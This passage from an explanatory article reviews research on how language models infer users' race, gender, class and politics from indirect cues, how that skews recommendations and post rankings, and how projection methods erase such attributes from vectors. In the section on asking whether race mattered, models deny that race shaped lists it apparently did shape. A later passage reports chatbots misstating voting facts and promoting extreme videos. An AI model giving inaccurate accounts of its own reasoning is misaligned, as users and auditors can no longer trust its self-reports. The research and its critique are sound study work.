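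For White users, the neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended were on average 39.2% White, whether or not the user stated their race. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the models' default suits White users best, so other users have to reveal more to get an equally suitable answer. But the figures would also be the same if the models ignored the sentence "Keep in mind that I am White". The models' replies fit that explanation, since they almost never mentioned taking a White user's race into account.

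The study's divergence scores, where 0 is a perfect match with where the user's group lives, are also evidence against White users getting better service. GPT-4o scored 0.61 for White users, 0.62 for Black users and 0.57 for both Hispanic and Asian users. By this measure, the default list is not especially close to where White people live. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that mentioning race changes the list more for Black users than for White users, who get much the same list either way.

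### Asking the model whether race mattered

After each list, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" and required a yes or no answer. The models usually answered yes when users from other groups had stated their race, but at most 7.7% of the time when the request contained only implicit cues.

The models' answers were somewhat related to their recommendations. When GPT-4o answered yes to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were on average 35.6% Black. When it answered no, they were 15.9% Black, still above the 12.5% for requests without any cue. When Gemini answered no, its recommended neighbourhoods were 17.8% Black, against 11.3% without a cue. There were exceptions. For example, when the smaller GPT-4o model answered no to Black users, the Black share at the universities it had recommended was practically the same as without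 a cue.

The researchers say that the models "obfuscate" the influence of race, which suggests an intention to hide it. A simpler explanation is that the model generates a plausible reply to a question about race, and if the conversation has never mentioned race, the plausible reply is "no". The model doesn't compare its list with the one it would have produced for somebody else. A user who wants to know whether a hobby made a difference would learn more by asking again in a new chat without mentioning the hobby.

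### When the label is the only information

Implicit cues matter less if the user provides real preferences, but new users often haven't provided any. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) tested this situation with small open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families. They gave each model a catalogue of 500 films, songs or universities and asked for the best 20 for a user described only as, say, "a girl" or "a German".

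With the medium-sized Gemma model, action films made up 35.0% of the list for a user without a label, 40.5% for "a boy", 32.0% for "a male", 18.0% for "a female" and 14.8% for "a girl". As with race, the list for an unlabelled user resembles one group's list more than the others, in this case that of male users.

The largest Gemma model gave an unlabelled user a list of films that was 91.3% Western. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the Western share of the 500 films on offer, which came from a ranking of highly rated films and may also have been mostly Western. The labels did have an effect, as the Western share fell to 22.0% for "a Japanese" and 48.0% for "a Chinese". It was 96.0% for "an African", higher than for "an American", but the catalogue may have contained almost no African films to recommend.

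Andre and colleagues then added that the user was an action film fan. The lists for labelled and unlabelled users became more alike, which they take as evidence that real preferences reduce bias. This is plausible, but some of the convergence arises because both lists draw on fewer films. Two random lists of 20 films share 0.8 films on average if they come from a catalogue of 500, and four if they come from the same 100 action films. A better test would describe a user whose preference goes against the stereotype, such as a girl who loves action films, and check whether the model recommends as many action films to her as to a boy who loves them.

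In these tests, the larger model was no fairer: labels changed the film and music lists of the largest Gemma model more than those of the medium one. The researchers suggest that the larger model follows the prompt more closely and so gives more weight to the label. When the prompt contains only a label, following it closely can mean relying on a stereotype.

### Where the guess sits inside a model

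All of these experiments compare a model's input with its output. To find the model's guess about the user in between, researchers use probes, as Lotan and Minkov did with SocialVec. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a list of numbers, known as activations. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, each list has 2,880 numbers. Researchers can use a probe to look for the user's gender in these numbers, just as they can with the 100 numbers in a user's vector.

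Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions in several open models that correspond to a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. The blog post *What gives you away*, which copies their probes, reports that a model's guesses about these traits form after the user's first message.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who also reconstructed X's vectors, made a more detailed study in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025). They wrote 2,500 messages in which a user states their gender, race and class. Each message also describes someone else, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probe has to learn to tell the user's traits from the other person's. The probes scored an AUC above 0.98 in the three largest of the four models tested.

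The researchers then applied the same probes to messages that stated none of these traits. When a message contained only a first name, the probe on the French model Magistral predicted the name's usual gender with an AUC of 0.989. When users mentioned their jobs, the position on the gender direction followed the real share of women in each occupation, with a rank correlation of 0.87 in the Chinese model Qwen. The class direction was less reliable, and its correlation with wages ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

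The directions also match popular stereotypes. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans rated 59 items, including foods, sports and vehicles, by gender, race and class. For gender and race, GPT-OSS put about 80% of the pairs of items in the same order as the respondents, compared with 50% by guessing. Among the foods, it placed beer nearest the male end and salad nearest the female end. For music and class, agreement was only 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

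The makers of the fourth model, OLMo, have published its training text, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could sample passages about people doing various jobs and sports and count how many of those people were women. For both jobs and sports, the share of women in these passages had a correlation of about 0.8 with the activity's position along OLMo's gender direction. So OLMo probably learned these associations from which things occur together in its data, much as SocialVec learns that two accounts attract similar people.

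None of this shows whether the models exaggerate, which Bordalo and colleagues' definition of a stereotype requires. A model could rank occupations correctly by their share of women and still treat a job that is 60% female as if only women did it. Testing for exaggeration would require comparing, for each job, the model's probability that the user is a woman with the actual percentage of women in that job.

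### When a hobby overrides what the user said

Guessing a user's trait is easier to excuse when the user hasn't stated it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested both cases. They generated 14,000 conversations with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating a trait, and then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. The topics were either neutral or stereotypical of one group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

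The researchers read the model's guess about the user's race by inserting the unfinished sentence "I think the race of this user is" and applying a probe to the activations at that point. When users hadn't stated their race, the probe on Gemma 2 classified them as Asian in 7.4% of conversations with neutral topics and 98.8% of those with Asian-associated topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0% and 24.6%.

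Users would not have noticed this by asking directly, because the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when asked "What is my race?" Indirect requests were more revealing. When asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

When users stated a trait at the start, the effect was weaker but didn't always disappear. If users introduced themselves as White and then discussed topics associated with another group, the probe on Gemma favoured that group over White. The probe on Llama usually matched what users had stated, but for gender it was wrong in up to 38.6% of conversations. This is close to the definition of stereotyping, because the model has direct evidence about the person and the group pattern still overrides it.

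The experiment makes such errors likely because it uses six stereotypical topics in a row, more than most conversations contain. The model may also infer a race only because the unfinished sentence prompts it to guess. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes avoid this problem because they read the activations at the end of the user's own message.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the guess. They took the probe's weights w for a group and added a multiple of them to the activations h while the model was generating its answer:

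h ← h + N·w

Steering towards the user's stated group worked well. By the end of the conversation, that group was the model's most probable answer in more than 77% of cases, and in 100% for many groups. N must be chosen carefully, because at high values the answers broke down until they consisted only of the group's name.

When the user had stated nothing, the researchers steered towards a "no information" category instead, but this mostly failed. In answers to indirect questions, the models mentioned the stereotyped group more often than without steering, possibly because adding a direction doesn't remove anything. If the activations are at 3 on an "Asian" axis and 0 on a "no information" axis, adding 2 to the second still leaves 3 on the first. The method can therefore restore an identity the user has stated, but it can't yet stop a model from inferring one when the user hasn't.

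### From the guess to the advice

Steering also provides the main evidence that a model's guess about the user affects its output. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti pushed activations along the race direction, the models' guesses about where the user's parents came from changed from France to Nigeria or the reverse. But that question asks directly about the user's background, so it doesn't test whether the guess affects advice. The evidence about advice comes from informal experiments on three small open models, in which steering towards a higher social class raised recommended salaries by 141%.

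Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested advice by placing a user's sport in the prompt, in the way that chatbots store facts from earlier chats. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to choose between a typically male job and a typically female one. They report that it chose the male one in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men, and in 62.5% when it was associated with women. (The article's chart labels these numbers as shares of stereotypical recommendations. If that is right, the 62.5% refers to typically female jobs, and the gap is 45 points instead of 20.)

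When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more information. A test that used only explicit requests would therefore have found almost no bias. But a sport reflects more than gender. People who enjoy boxing may want different jobs from people who enjoy dancing, whatever their gender, and the experiment didn't compare men and women who do the same sport. The results for first names are harder to explain this way, because a first name is poor evidence of anything but gender, age and background. GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and Zumba twice as often to users with female names as to users with male ones.

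Informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 in 2026 suggest that newer models make similar guesses but don't always use them. The tester first asked the models to invent characters from names alone. A character called José earned about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. When users with the same names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both.

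The tester then created two users without stating their class. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same salary question, and Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second. When the tester asked afterwards what these users earned, Gemini guessed $800,000 or more for the first and about $85,000 for the second. Its income guesses differed roughly tenfold, while its salary recommendations differed by about 2%. Medical advice didn't vary by name either. All 40 replies to users with chest symptoms told them to get checked.

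Requests about taste gave different results. The models described a user who wrote "hii", an emoji and two exclamation marks as probably a woman, and were more likely to recommend romance novels to that user. They were more likely to recommend science fiction and thrillers to a user who asked bluntly. Their travel suggestions emphasised safety and wellness for users who seemed female, and adventure and nightlife for users who seemed male. Suggestions for gifts and parties showed a similar pattern.

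The tester suggests that later training changed when the models use their guesses about the user, but did not remove the guesses. The models seem to use them where this could pass for personalisation, but not where it would look like discrimination. If so, songs, films and accounts to follow are the kinds of recommendations that the guesses still affect.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The tester reports few sample sizes, and a cheerful writing style may be a real clue to someone's taste in books. The finding that career advice hardly changed also conflicts with the GPT-5 results, though the newer models or the different prompts could explain the difference. GPT-5 had to name one of two jobs, so it could not give a neutral answer.

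### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Voting advice is a harder test of whether models limit such guesses, because a political opinion is both a preference and a sensitive attribute. Companies have tried to keep chatbots from endorsing anyone, with mixed success. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference. Before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

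Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, removed the user's identity altogether. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate policy, with the importance of each issue to the voter, and asked which party the voter should support. They compared its answers with a standard formula for how well a party j fits a voter:

fit_j = − Σ_i w_i |x_i − z_ij|

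Here x_i is the voter's position on issue i, z_ij is the party's position according to political scientists, and w_i is the importance of the issue. A perfect match scores 0.

Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for just under 70% of voters. For a slim majority of voters, Gemini recommended a party that fitted them better than the one they had voted for, and the benefit was largest for people with little education or little interest in politics. But it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

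Gemini may have been stereotyping the parties. It can't have been stereotyping the voters by gender or class, because it knew only their opinions. Suppose a voter is at 8 on an immigration scale where 11 is the most restrictive and at 4 on a climate scale where 11 puts the economy first, and gives the two issues an importance of 5 and 3. With each distance weighted by importance, an invented moderate party at 7 and 5 scores −8 and an invented hardline party at 11 and 10 scores −33, so the moderate party fits far better. But a model that links "wants less immigration" with the party best known for it would choose the hardline one.

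This may or may not explain the AfD's lead, and Atkinson and Saproza say such biases are extremely difficult to trace. Gemini could also be wrong about what the parties stand for. *Polistemics* (2026) tested three models on party positions in the German and Dutch elections of 2025 and found that the models' errors differed from party to party.

The best evidence on whether political answers depend on the user comes from real accounts. For Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans in five states with close Senate races let a browser extension put questions to their ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats on and twice with it off. The repeats matter because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting is the same. Two other language models then rated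 every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers had used memory.

With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This shift is tiny, but individual answers could move much further. For one Democrat in Michigan, whose question named the protection of democracy as the main concern, the rating went from 0 without memory to −3 with it. That difference could be chance, since it comes from a single pair of answers. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice were outright endorsements, both with memory on. The project describes its results as preliminary.

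This counterfactual test uses real people, which makes it more realistic than invented prompts, but it varies everything ChatGPT has stored about the user at once. The shift is a response to the user's own words if they had told ChatGPT months earlier that they voted Democratic, but it looks much more like stereotyping if they had mentioned only a job and a neighbourhood. Switching memory off doesn't remove every cue, because a chatbot often still has access to the user's full name and approximate location.

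## Whose posts language models choose to show

A language model that picks posts for a reader also determines which authors get read. Authors whose posts are rarely picked lose an audience, even though a reader who misses one good post will usually find another. To measure bias in which authors are picked, Pagan and colleagues had three language models choose among real Twitter posts whose authors had described themselves in a survey.

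### Ten posts out of a hundred

The 10,000 posts came from 1,000 members of a panel run by the polling company YouGov. Pagan and colleagues credit the data to *How Many People Live in Political Bubbles on Social Media?* (Eady, Nagler and colleagues, 2019). The members had reported nine characteristics, including age, gender, race, ideology, education and income. Pagan and colleagues sorted the posts by date and divided them into 100 pools of 100. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the top ten posts in each pool.

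They gave the models six goals. The neutral instruction was just "Rank these posts", and the others asked for posts that were interesting to a general audience, popular, engaging, informative or controversial. They also varied what the models could see. Some models saw only the text, while others also saw figures about the author's account (such as followers), figures about the post (such as likes), or both. At the highest level, they saw all of this and the author's survey answers. They tested all 90 combinations of model, goal and information on the same pools, which produced 9,000 lists.

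### Results from the text alone

Even when given only the text of posts, the models clearly favoured some kinds over others. Under the neutral instruction, the share of posts about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among those not recommended. Recommended posts were also 14 to 40 characters longer on average, depending on the goal. The average post in the collection had 92 characters. The models favoured negative and opinionated posts and tended to avoid posts that mentioned other users.

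These preferences affected which groups of authors the models recommended. The table gives each group's average directional skew over the models and goals, except for Black authors, where it gives the median. The last two columns are estimates that assume each group wrote posts in proportion to its size.

| Authors | Share of authors | Skew, in points | Share of recommendations | Change from a proportional share |
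|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | 18.0% | +3.5 | 21.2% | +18% |
| 25–34 | 15.7% | −2.7 | 13.3% | −15% |
| Left-leaning | 20.4% | +3.8 | 23.8% | +17% |
| Centrist | 31.3% | −4.9 | 26.9% | −14% |
| Centre-right | 17.2% | −2.4 | 15.0% | −13% |
| Right-leaning | 10.4% | +2.6 | 12.7% | +23% |
| Black | 8.6% | −2.1 | 6.7% | −22% |

Centrists have the largest skew in points, but Black authors lose a larger proportion of their recommendations. All three models under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. That estimate is less certain than the others because it is based on only 86 people. Choosing 1,000 posts at random would typically produce a skew of about 0.9 points in either direction for a group of this size. Averaging over models and goals doesn't remove much of this uncertainty, because the models chose from the same posts for every goal.

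Claude and Gemini favoured posts by men, while GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured posts by women. The results for education and income also varied between models.

### Why older authors gain

Older authors wrote more about the topics the models preferred. News and social issues made up 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over, compared with 15.3% for those aged 18 to 24 (a group of only 16 people) and 34.7% for the whole sample.

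By a rough calculation, this preference for news could produce most of the age skew. Under the neutral instruction, the 27.6-point difference gives a news post about a 17% chance of being in the top ten, and any other post about 6%. If only this preference mattered, the average post by an author over 65 would have an 11.5% chance, compared with 7.9% for the youngest authors and 10% overall. The skew for over-65s would then be about +3.1 points, close to the +3.5 that Pagan and colleagues measured across all six goals.

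The age difference in posting also appears outside this sample. Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* (2022) analysed tweets posted from May 2020 to May 2021 by a representative sample of American adults on the platform. Political tweets made up 36% of the typical user's tweets among those aged 50 or over, and 7% among younger users.

If topic were the whole explanation, the models would not be stereotyping anyone. A student who posts about the federal budget would do as well as a pensioner who does the same. Older people as a group would still get more than their share of readers, because they post more about the topics the models favor. Hiding authors' ages would not change this, because the models in this test never saw them.

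### After controlling for content

To check how much of the skew comes from content, Pagan and colleagues used a conditional logit, a statistical model of choices from a fixed set. Each language model had to pick exactly ten posts from a hundred, so picking one meant leaving out another. The conditional logit takes account of this by asking how probable the chosen ten were, compared with every other possible set of ten from the same pool:

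L_s(β) = exp( Σ_{i ∈ K_s} x_i · β ) / Σ_S exp( Σ_{i ∈ S} x_i · β )

Here K_s is the set of ten posts that the model chose from pool s, x_i lists the characteristics of post i and its author, and β gives each characteristic a weight. The denominator is a sum over about 17 trillion possible sets S, so the program uses a shortcut to calculate it. It then looks for the weights that make the model's actual choices most probable.

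Suppose a model must choose two posts out of three, and only post A is by someone over 65. If the weight for being over 65 is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, each of the two sets that include A is twice as likely to be chosen as the set without it. The probability of choosing A is then 4/5. With a weight of 0 it would be 2/3, the same as for the other posts.

Pagan and colleagues first fitted the weights using only the post authors' demographic characteristics and found 78 statistically significant associations, counting each model separately. When they added the posts' topic, length, sentiment and other measured features, the median weight shrank by 32.8%, 25 associations were no longer significant and three changed direction.

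After the adjustment, all three models still favoured left-leaning authors, but none significantly favoured right-leaning ones, whose advantage seems to have come mostly from what they wrote about. The under-representation of Black authors remained significant only for Claude. The skews for authors over 65 and for those aged 25 to 34 remained significant for all three models.

The 32.8% probably underestimates the role of content, because the measures of content are crude. One topic category covers both a link to a weather warning and an angry paragraph about abortion. If older authors write more of whichever kind of post the models prefer, the calculation will attribute that preference to age.

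The models may also infer something about a post's author and use it. When Pagan and colleagues asked them to guess authors' traits from single posts, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly refused. Claude guessed race correctly 79% of the time, as often as if it had always answered "white", and recognised only 17% of the Black authors. It did somewhat better on gender, guessing correctly 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common gender. These results are only weak evidence that the models don't infer identity, because Neplenbroek and colleagues used probes to find guesses about users that models hardly ever stated when asked.

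The significance tests also probably make some of the associations look more certain than they are. The data include about ten posts from each author, and the models ranked every post under all six goals, but the method described in the paper doesn't adjust for this repetition. Agreement between the three models doesn't solve the problem, because they all ranked the same people's posts. Even the over-representation of the Asian group, which was tiny, appeared in all three.

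### Likes, followers and disclosed traits

When the models could see how many likes each post had, likes accounted for 2.3% of the variation in which posts they chose, up from 0.3% when they saw only text. The average recommended post had 7.8 likes instead of 2.8, and its author had about 116,000 followers instead of 57,000. A few huge accounts dominate the follower averages, since the median author had only 133 followers. In a set of 1,000 recommendations, a single post from an account with 10 million followers raises the average by 10,000.

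Follower counts had little effect when the models saw them without likes. But when the models saw likes without follower counts, they still chose more posts from large accounts, because those accounts get more likes.

Likes partly reflect earlier exposure. Most existing skews grew when the models saw the platform data, although older authors lost some of their advantage. Between the lowest and highest levels of information, the median skew rose from +4.0 to +8.2 points for left-leaning authors, but fell from −5.0 to −9.1 for centrists and from +1.3 to −2.5 for Republicans.

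Most of this change came from the platform data, and adding the survey answers had little further effect on average. The models may have learned to ignore such labels, or the text and likes may already have contained most of the information the models would have used. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the survey answers appeared only alongside the platform data and every post had its real author's details. A counterfactual test would show a model the same post twice, attributed once to a white man and once to a Black woman.

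On Bluesky, an author's history affects ranking even when the text is identical. The platform lets anyone publish a feed with its own ranking rules. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) identified 64,853 sets of identical posts by different authors, made at about the same time, across 250 feeds. Most were headlines, fan hashtags and greetings. In a third of the sets, one copy was in a feed's top 50 and another was not. When a feed had shown one author before but had not shown the other since data collection began, the new author's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. In the 746 of these comparisons where the new author had more followers, the new author's copy ranked lower 74% of the time.

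These feeds don't necessarily use language models, and some may accept posts only from approved members, which would explain part of the gap. Wang and Singhal also had no demographic data on the people posting. But their results suggest that a group with little previous exposure could remain at a disadvantage even if its members wrote the same posts as everyone else.

### "Controversial" and "popular" as goals

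The goal strongly affected the results, as a comparison of the popular and controversial instructions shows. These figures are for text alone, averaged over the three models.

| | Popular | Controversial |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in selection associated with topic | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| Skew towards older authors | −1.7 points | +11.5 points |
| Skew towards male authors | −0.8 points | +11.5 points |
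| Skew towards centrists | −2.3 points | −7.9 points |

When the goal was controversy, the models relied much more on topic and chose more posts from groups who write about contentious topics. For the popular goal, the average gender skew was near zero because GPT-4o Mini favoured women and the other two models favoured men.

Asking for popular posts produced small skews only when the models had no engagement data. With text alone, the average skew across all groups was between 1.1 and 1.7 points for the popular, engaging and neutral goals, and between 2.7 and 3.4 for the controversial and informative ones. At the highest level of information, it rose to between 2.4 and 3.1 points for the first three goals and to about 3.7 for the other two. A real platform would normally have engagement data, so changing the instruction would probably reduce skew less than the text-only results suggest.

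Some of the skew may also result from following the instruction correctly. A reader who wants debate will get more posts about politics, and older people write more of those. The skew under the neutral instruction is harder to justify this way, because that instruction gave the models no reason to prefer news. The prompt told the models to rank posts by relevance without specifying to whom, so they had to use their own standard.

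### An earlier audit with guessed labels

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, found what looked like a simple political bias. It tested the same GPT and Claude models and an older Gemini on posts from Twitter, Bluesky and Reddit, again having them choose ten posts from each hundred. The team had no survey answers, so it used two small language models to infer the gender, politics and minority status of the 279 Twitter authors from their profiles and posts. If the two models disagreed, the label was "unknown".

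That audit compared recommended posts with the whole pool. Dividing its figures by 0.9 makes them comparable with skews measured against the posts passed over:

| | Earlier audit | Survey-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning, share of authors | 17.9% | 20.4% |
| Right-leaning, share of authors | 43.4% | 10.4% |
| Skew for left-leaning authors | +10.0 points | +3.8 points |
| Skew for right-leaning authors | −4.7 points | +2.6 points |
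| Skew for the remaining large group | −5.6 points (unknown) | −4.9 points (centrist) |

The earlier result suggested that the models favoured the left over the right, but in the survey-based study they favoured both ends of the left-right scale over the middle.

The labels could account for part of this difference. The two small models assigned a political leaning only if they found evidence of it in the author's profile or posts, so those labelled left or right were mostly people who wrote about politics. Those who rarely did were labelled "unknown", a category that covered 36.6% of the authors. It probably contained many moderates, since the audit labelled almost nobody as near the centre. The low share of recommendations for "unknown" authors may therefore be the same pattern as the low share for centrists in the later study.

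Labels alone don't easily explain why right-leaning authors' share of the posts shown fell in one study and rose in the other. The studies also sampled different authors, and the earlier sample had only about 50 labelled left-leaning, so a few of them who wrote the kind of posts the models tend to choose could have had a large effect. Running the same guessing procedure on the 1,000 survey respondents would show how much the labels matter.

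In both studies, the models favoured left-leaning authors. In the later study, this preference remained after adjusting for content. In the earlier audit, it almost disappeared when Pagan and colleagues asked for popular posts, so it also depends on the goal.

### Fixed pools and retired models

The experiments leave out most of what happens in a real feed. The models chose from fixed pools, had no information about the reader and got no feedback on their choices. The researchers didn't have people or an ordinary recommender choose from the same pools, so the results can't show whether language models distribute attention more or less equally than the systems they might replace. X's Grok-based ranker learns from users' behaviour, so it may act quite differently. The experiments are closer to Attie, a Bluesky tool that uses Claude to build a feed from a written description.

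The authors a language model favours could depend on what it knows about the reader. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the recent viewing history of real YouTube users and had them reorder the site's suggestions. When told only to personalise the list, the models narrowed the range of political views near the top. Two of the three also promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos to people who had already watched such material. The third, which usually declines openly partisan requests, did not. A personalised feed might therefore favour right-leaning authors for some readers and left-leaning authors for others, and averaging over readers would hide this difference.

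The YouGov sample is also older and more centrist than Twitter's users were, so the skews may be larger or smaller on the platform as a whole. Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because the researchers aren't allowed to share the posts and companies are retiring the models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms on 30 November 2026, four weeks after the date on the paper. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o Mini in January 2027.

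## Removing sensitive information from user vectors

To remove an attribute such as politics or gender from user vectors, an engineer can use a probe to find the direction along which the attribute varies, then subtract each vector's component along that direction. This is called projection. The engineer can't simply delete a number from each vector, because the numbers aren't labelled by attribute.

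### Subtracting a direction

If x is a vector and w is a direction of length 1, the projected vector is

x′ = x − (x · w) w

For example, the vector (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. To remove the direction, the program subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from the vector, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this new vector with the direction is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same procedure brings every other vector's dot product with the direction to 0, so a probe that uses only this direction gives the same answer for everyone.

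In SocialVec, this projection would remove one dimension out of 100. The program would only have to project the accounts' vectors, because projecting them before averaging gives the same user vector as projecting the average.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, made the method well known by applying it to word vectors. They subtracted "he" from "she", did the same for nine similar pairs, and took the main direction that the differences shared. They then projected this direction out of the vectors for words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", but not words such as "mother". The program completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse" before projection and "physician" afterwards. Crowd workers judged 19% of the program's top 150 analogies to be stereotypes before projection and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests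 of word meaning hardly changed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also noticed a subtler gender bias in the position of "receptionist", which was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. Accounts A and B in the invented population are linked in the same way, since they have nothing in common except mostly male followers. After projection, "receptionist" was no longer among the words closest to the softball end of the scale from "softball" to "football".

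Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most links of this kind survive projection. They took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender and clustered their projected vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original gender of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before projection. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 projected words correctly predicted the original gender of 88.9% of 4,000 others.

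Projection leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A sports reporter's account would also stay near other accounts that mostly men follow, so a recommender that ranks by closeness would give much the same recommendations as before. Some of the remaining similarity is harmless, since nurses and caregivers do similar work whatever their gender. Gonen and Goldberg also tested the most strongly gendered words, which are presumably the easiest to sort by gender.

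### Repeating the projection

To remove gender from word vectors, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trained a linear classifier to predict gender, projected out the direction it used, and repeated this 35 times, training a new classifier on what was left each time. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "she" minus "he", reduced it only to 80.7%. Gender was therefore spread over many directions that people would not have thought to look for.

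After all 35 rounds, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, while a different non-linear classifier, the type that Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance. So when one classifier fails to find an attribute, another may still succeed.

Thirty-five rounds would also use up more than a third of SocialVec's dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the groups' average vectors, blocked linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the other relationships between words less. *LEACE* (2023) contains a proof that explains why. A linear probe trained in the usual way can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average vector. The smallest change that achieves this is

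r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that separates the groups' averages, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this removes one direction from the rescaled space, and the program calculates it in one step without training any classifiers.

Groups with equal averages can still differ greatly. Suppose that, after erasure, men's accounts are at 2 and −2 on some scale and women's are at 0.5 and −0.5. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe learns nothing, but the rule "more than 1 away from zero" identifies every man. This can also affect a recommender. If it multiplies each account's number by the user's, then for a user at 1 the men's accounts score 2 and −2 and the women's score 0.5 and −0.5. The average scores are equal, but a man's account ranks first, as it also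 does for a user at −1.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method meant to remove traces of sensitive information. The method uses neural networks instead of linear classifiers to decide how to project each vector.

### The test on X's reconstructed vectors

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried repeated projection on the vectors they had reconstructed from X's suggestions and follow links. They kept removing the direction most correlated with users' left–right positions until no remaining direction had a correlation above 0.194, a level that shuffled data rarely exceeded. They then used the original and the projected vectors to compute 50 suggested accounts for each user.

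A list's political diversity here is the standard deviation of the suggested accounts' left–right positions. Projection raised average diversity by nearly half of the typical variation between lists (Cohen's d = 0.477). If the values follow a bell curve, the average list after projection was more diverse than about 68% of the lists before it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the suggestions stayed relevant. They used a program to sort each account's last 200 posts into 19 broad topics, then compared the topics of the accounts on the old and new lists. The average cosine similarity was 0.948. The match between users' interest in news and that of the suggested accounts also hardly changed.

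This is a weak test of relevance, because nobody asked the users. Suppose a supporter of the left-wing party La France Insoumise received 50 suggestions of accounts from the far-right Rassemblement National. The topics would match well, since both sides post mostly about news and politics, but the user might not want to follow any of the accounts. Whether a user welcomes an account depends partly on its political leaning, which the 19 topics leave out.

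The one measurable loss was that the projected vectors contained 20.6% less information about which accounts X had suggested. That figure compares the vectors with X's choices, which may not be what users want. A better test would be to hide some of the accounts each user already follows and check whether the new ranking still finds them, and the best would be to show people the suggestions.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that they removed only linear traces, but argue that this is enough because X ranks accounts by multiplying vectors. The example with numbers at 2 and 0.5 shows why this may not be enough. Removing linear traces equalises the groups' average scores, but a list of suggestions contains only the accounts with the highest scores. They also warn that more diverse suggestions may not be better, since some studies have found that exposure to the other side increases hostility.

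*Random Walks with Erasure* (2021) has the same goal but uses sensitive information instead of removing it. It estimates users' left–right positions from what they share and diversifies their recommendations based on those positions.

### Changing the random walks

Other methods change how a program learns the vectors. Many graph embeddings start with random walks, in which the program repeatedly moves from one account to a connected one and records the accounts it visits. It then treats the record as a sentence for a method like Word2Vec. Fairwalk, which Rahman and colleagues introduced in 2019, chooses each step by first picking a group at random, with equal chances for each, and then picking a neighbour from that group.

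In the invented population, this would remove the link between A and B entirely. Nine in ten of A's 200 followers are men, so an ordinary step from A to one of its followers has a 16.4% chance of reaching someone who also follows B. Fairwalk reaches a man half the time, so the chance falls to 10%, the average of the 18% of men and 2% of women who follow B. Since 10% of the whole population follows B, this is the chance expected if A and B were unrelated.

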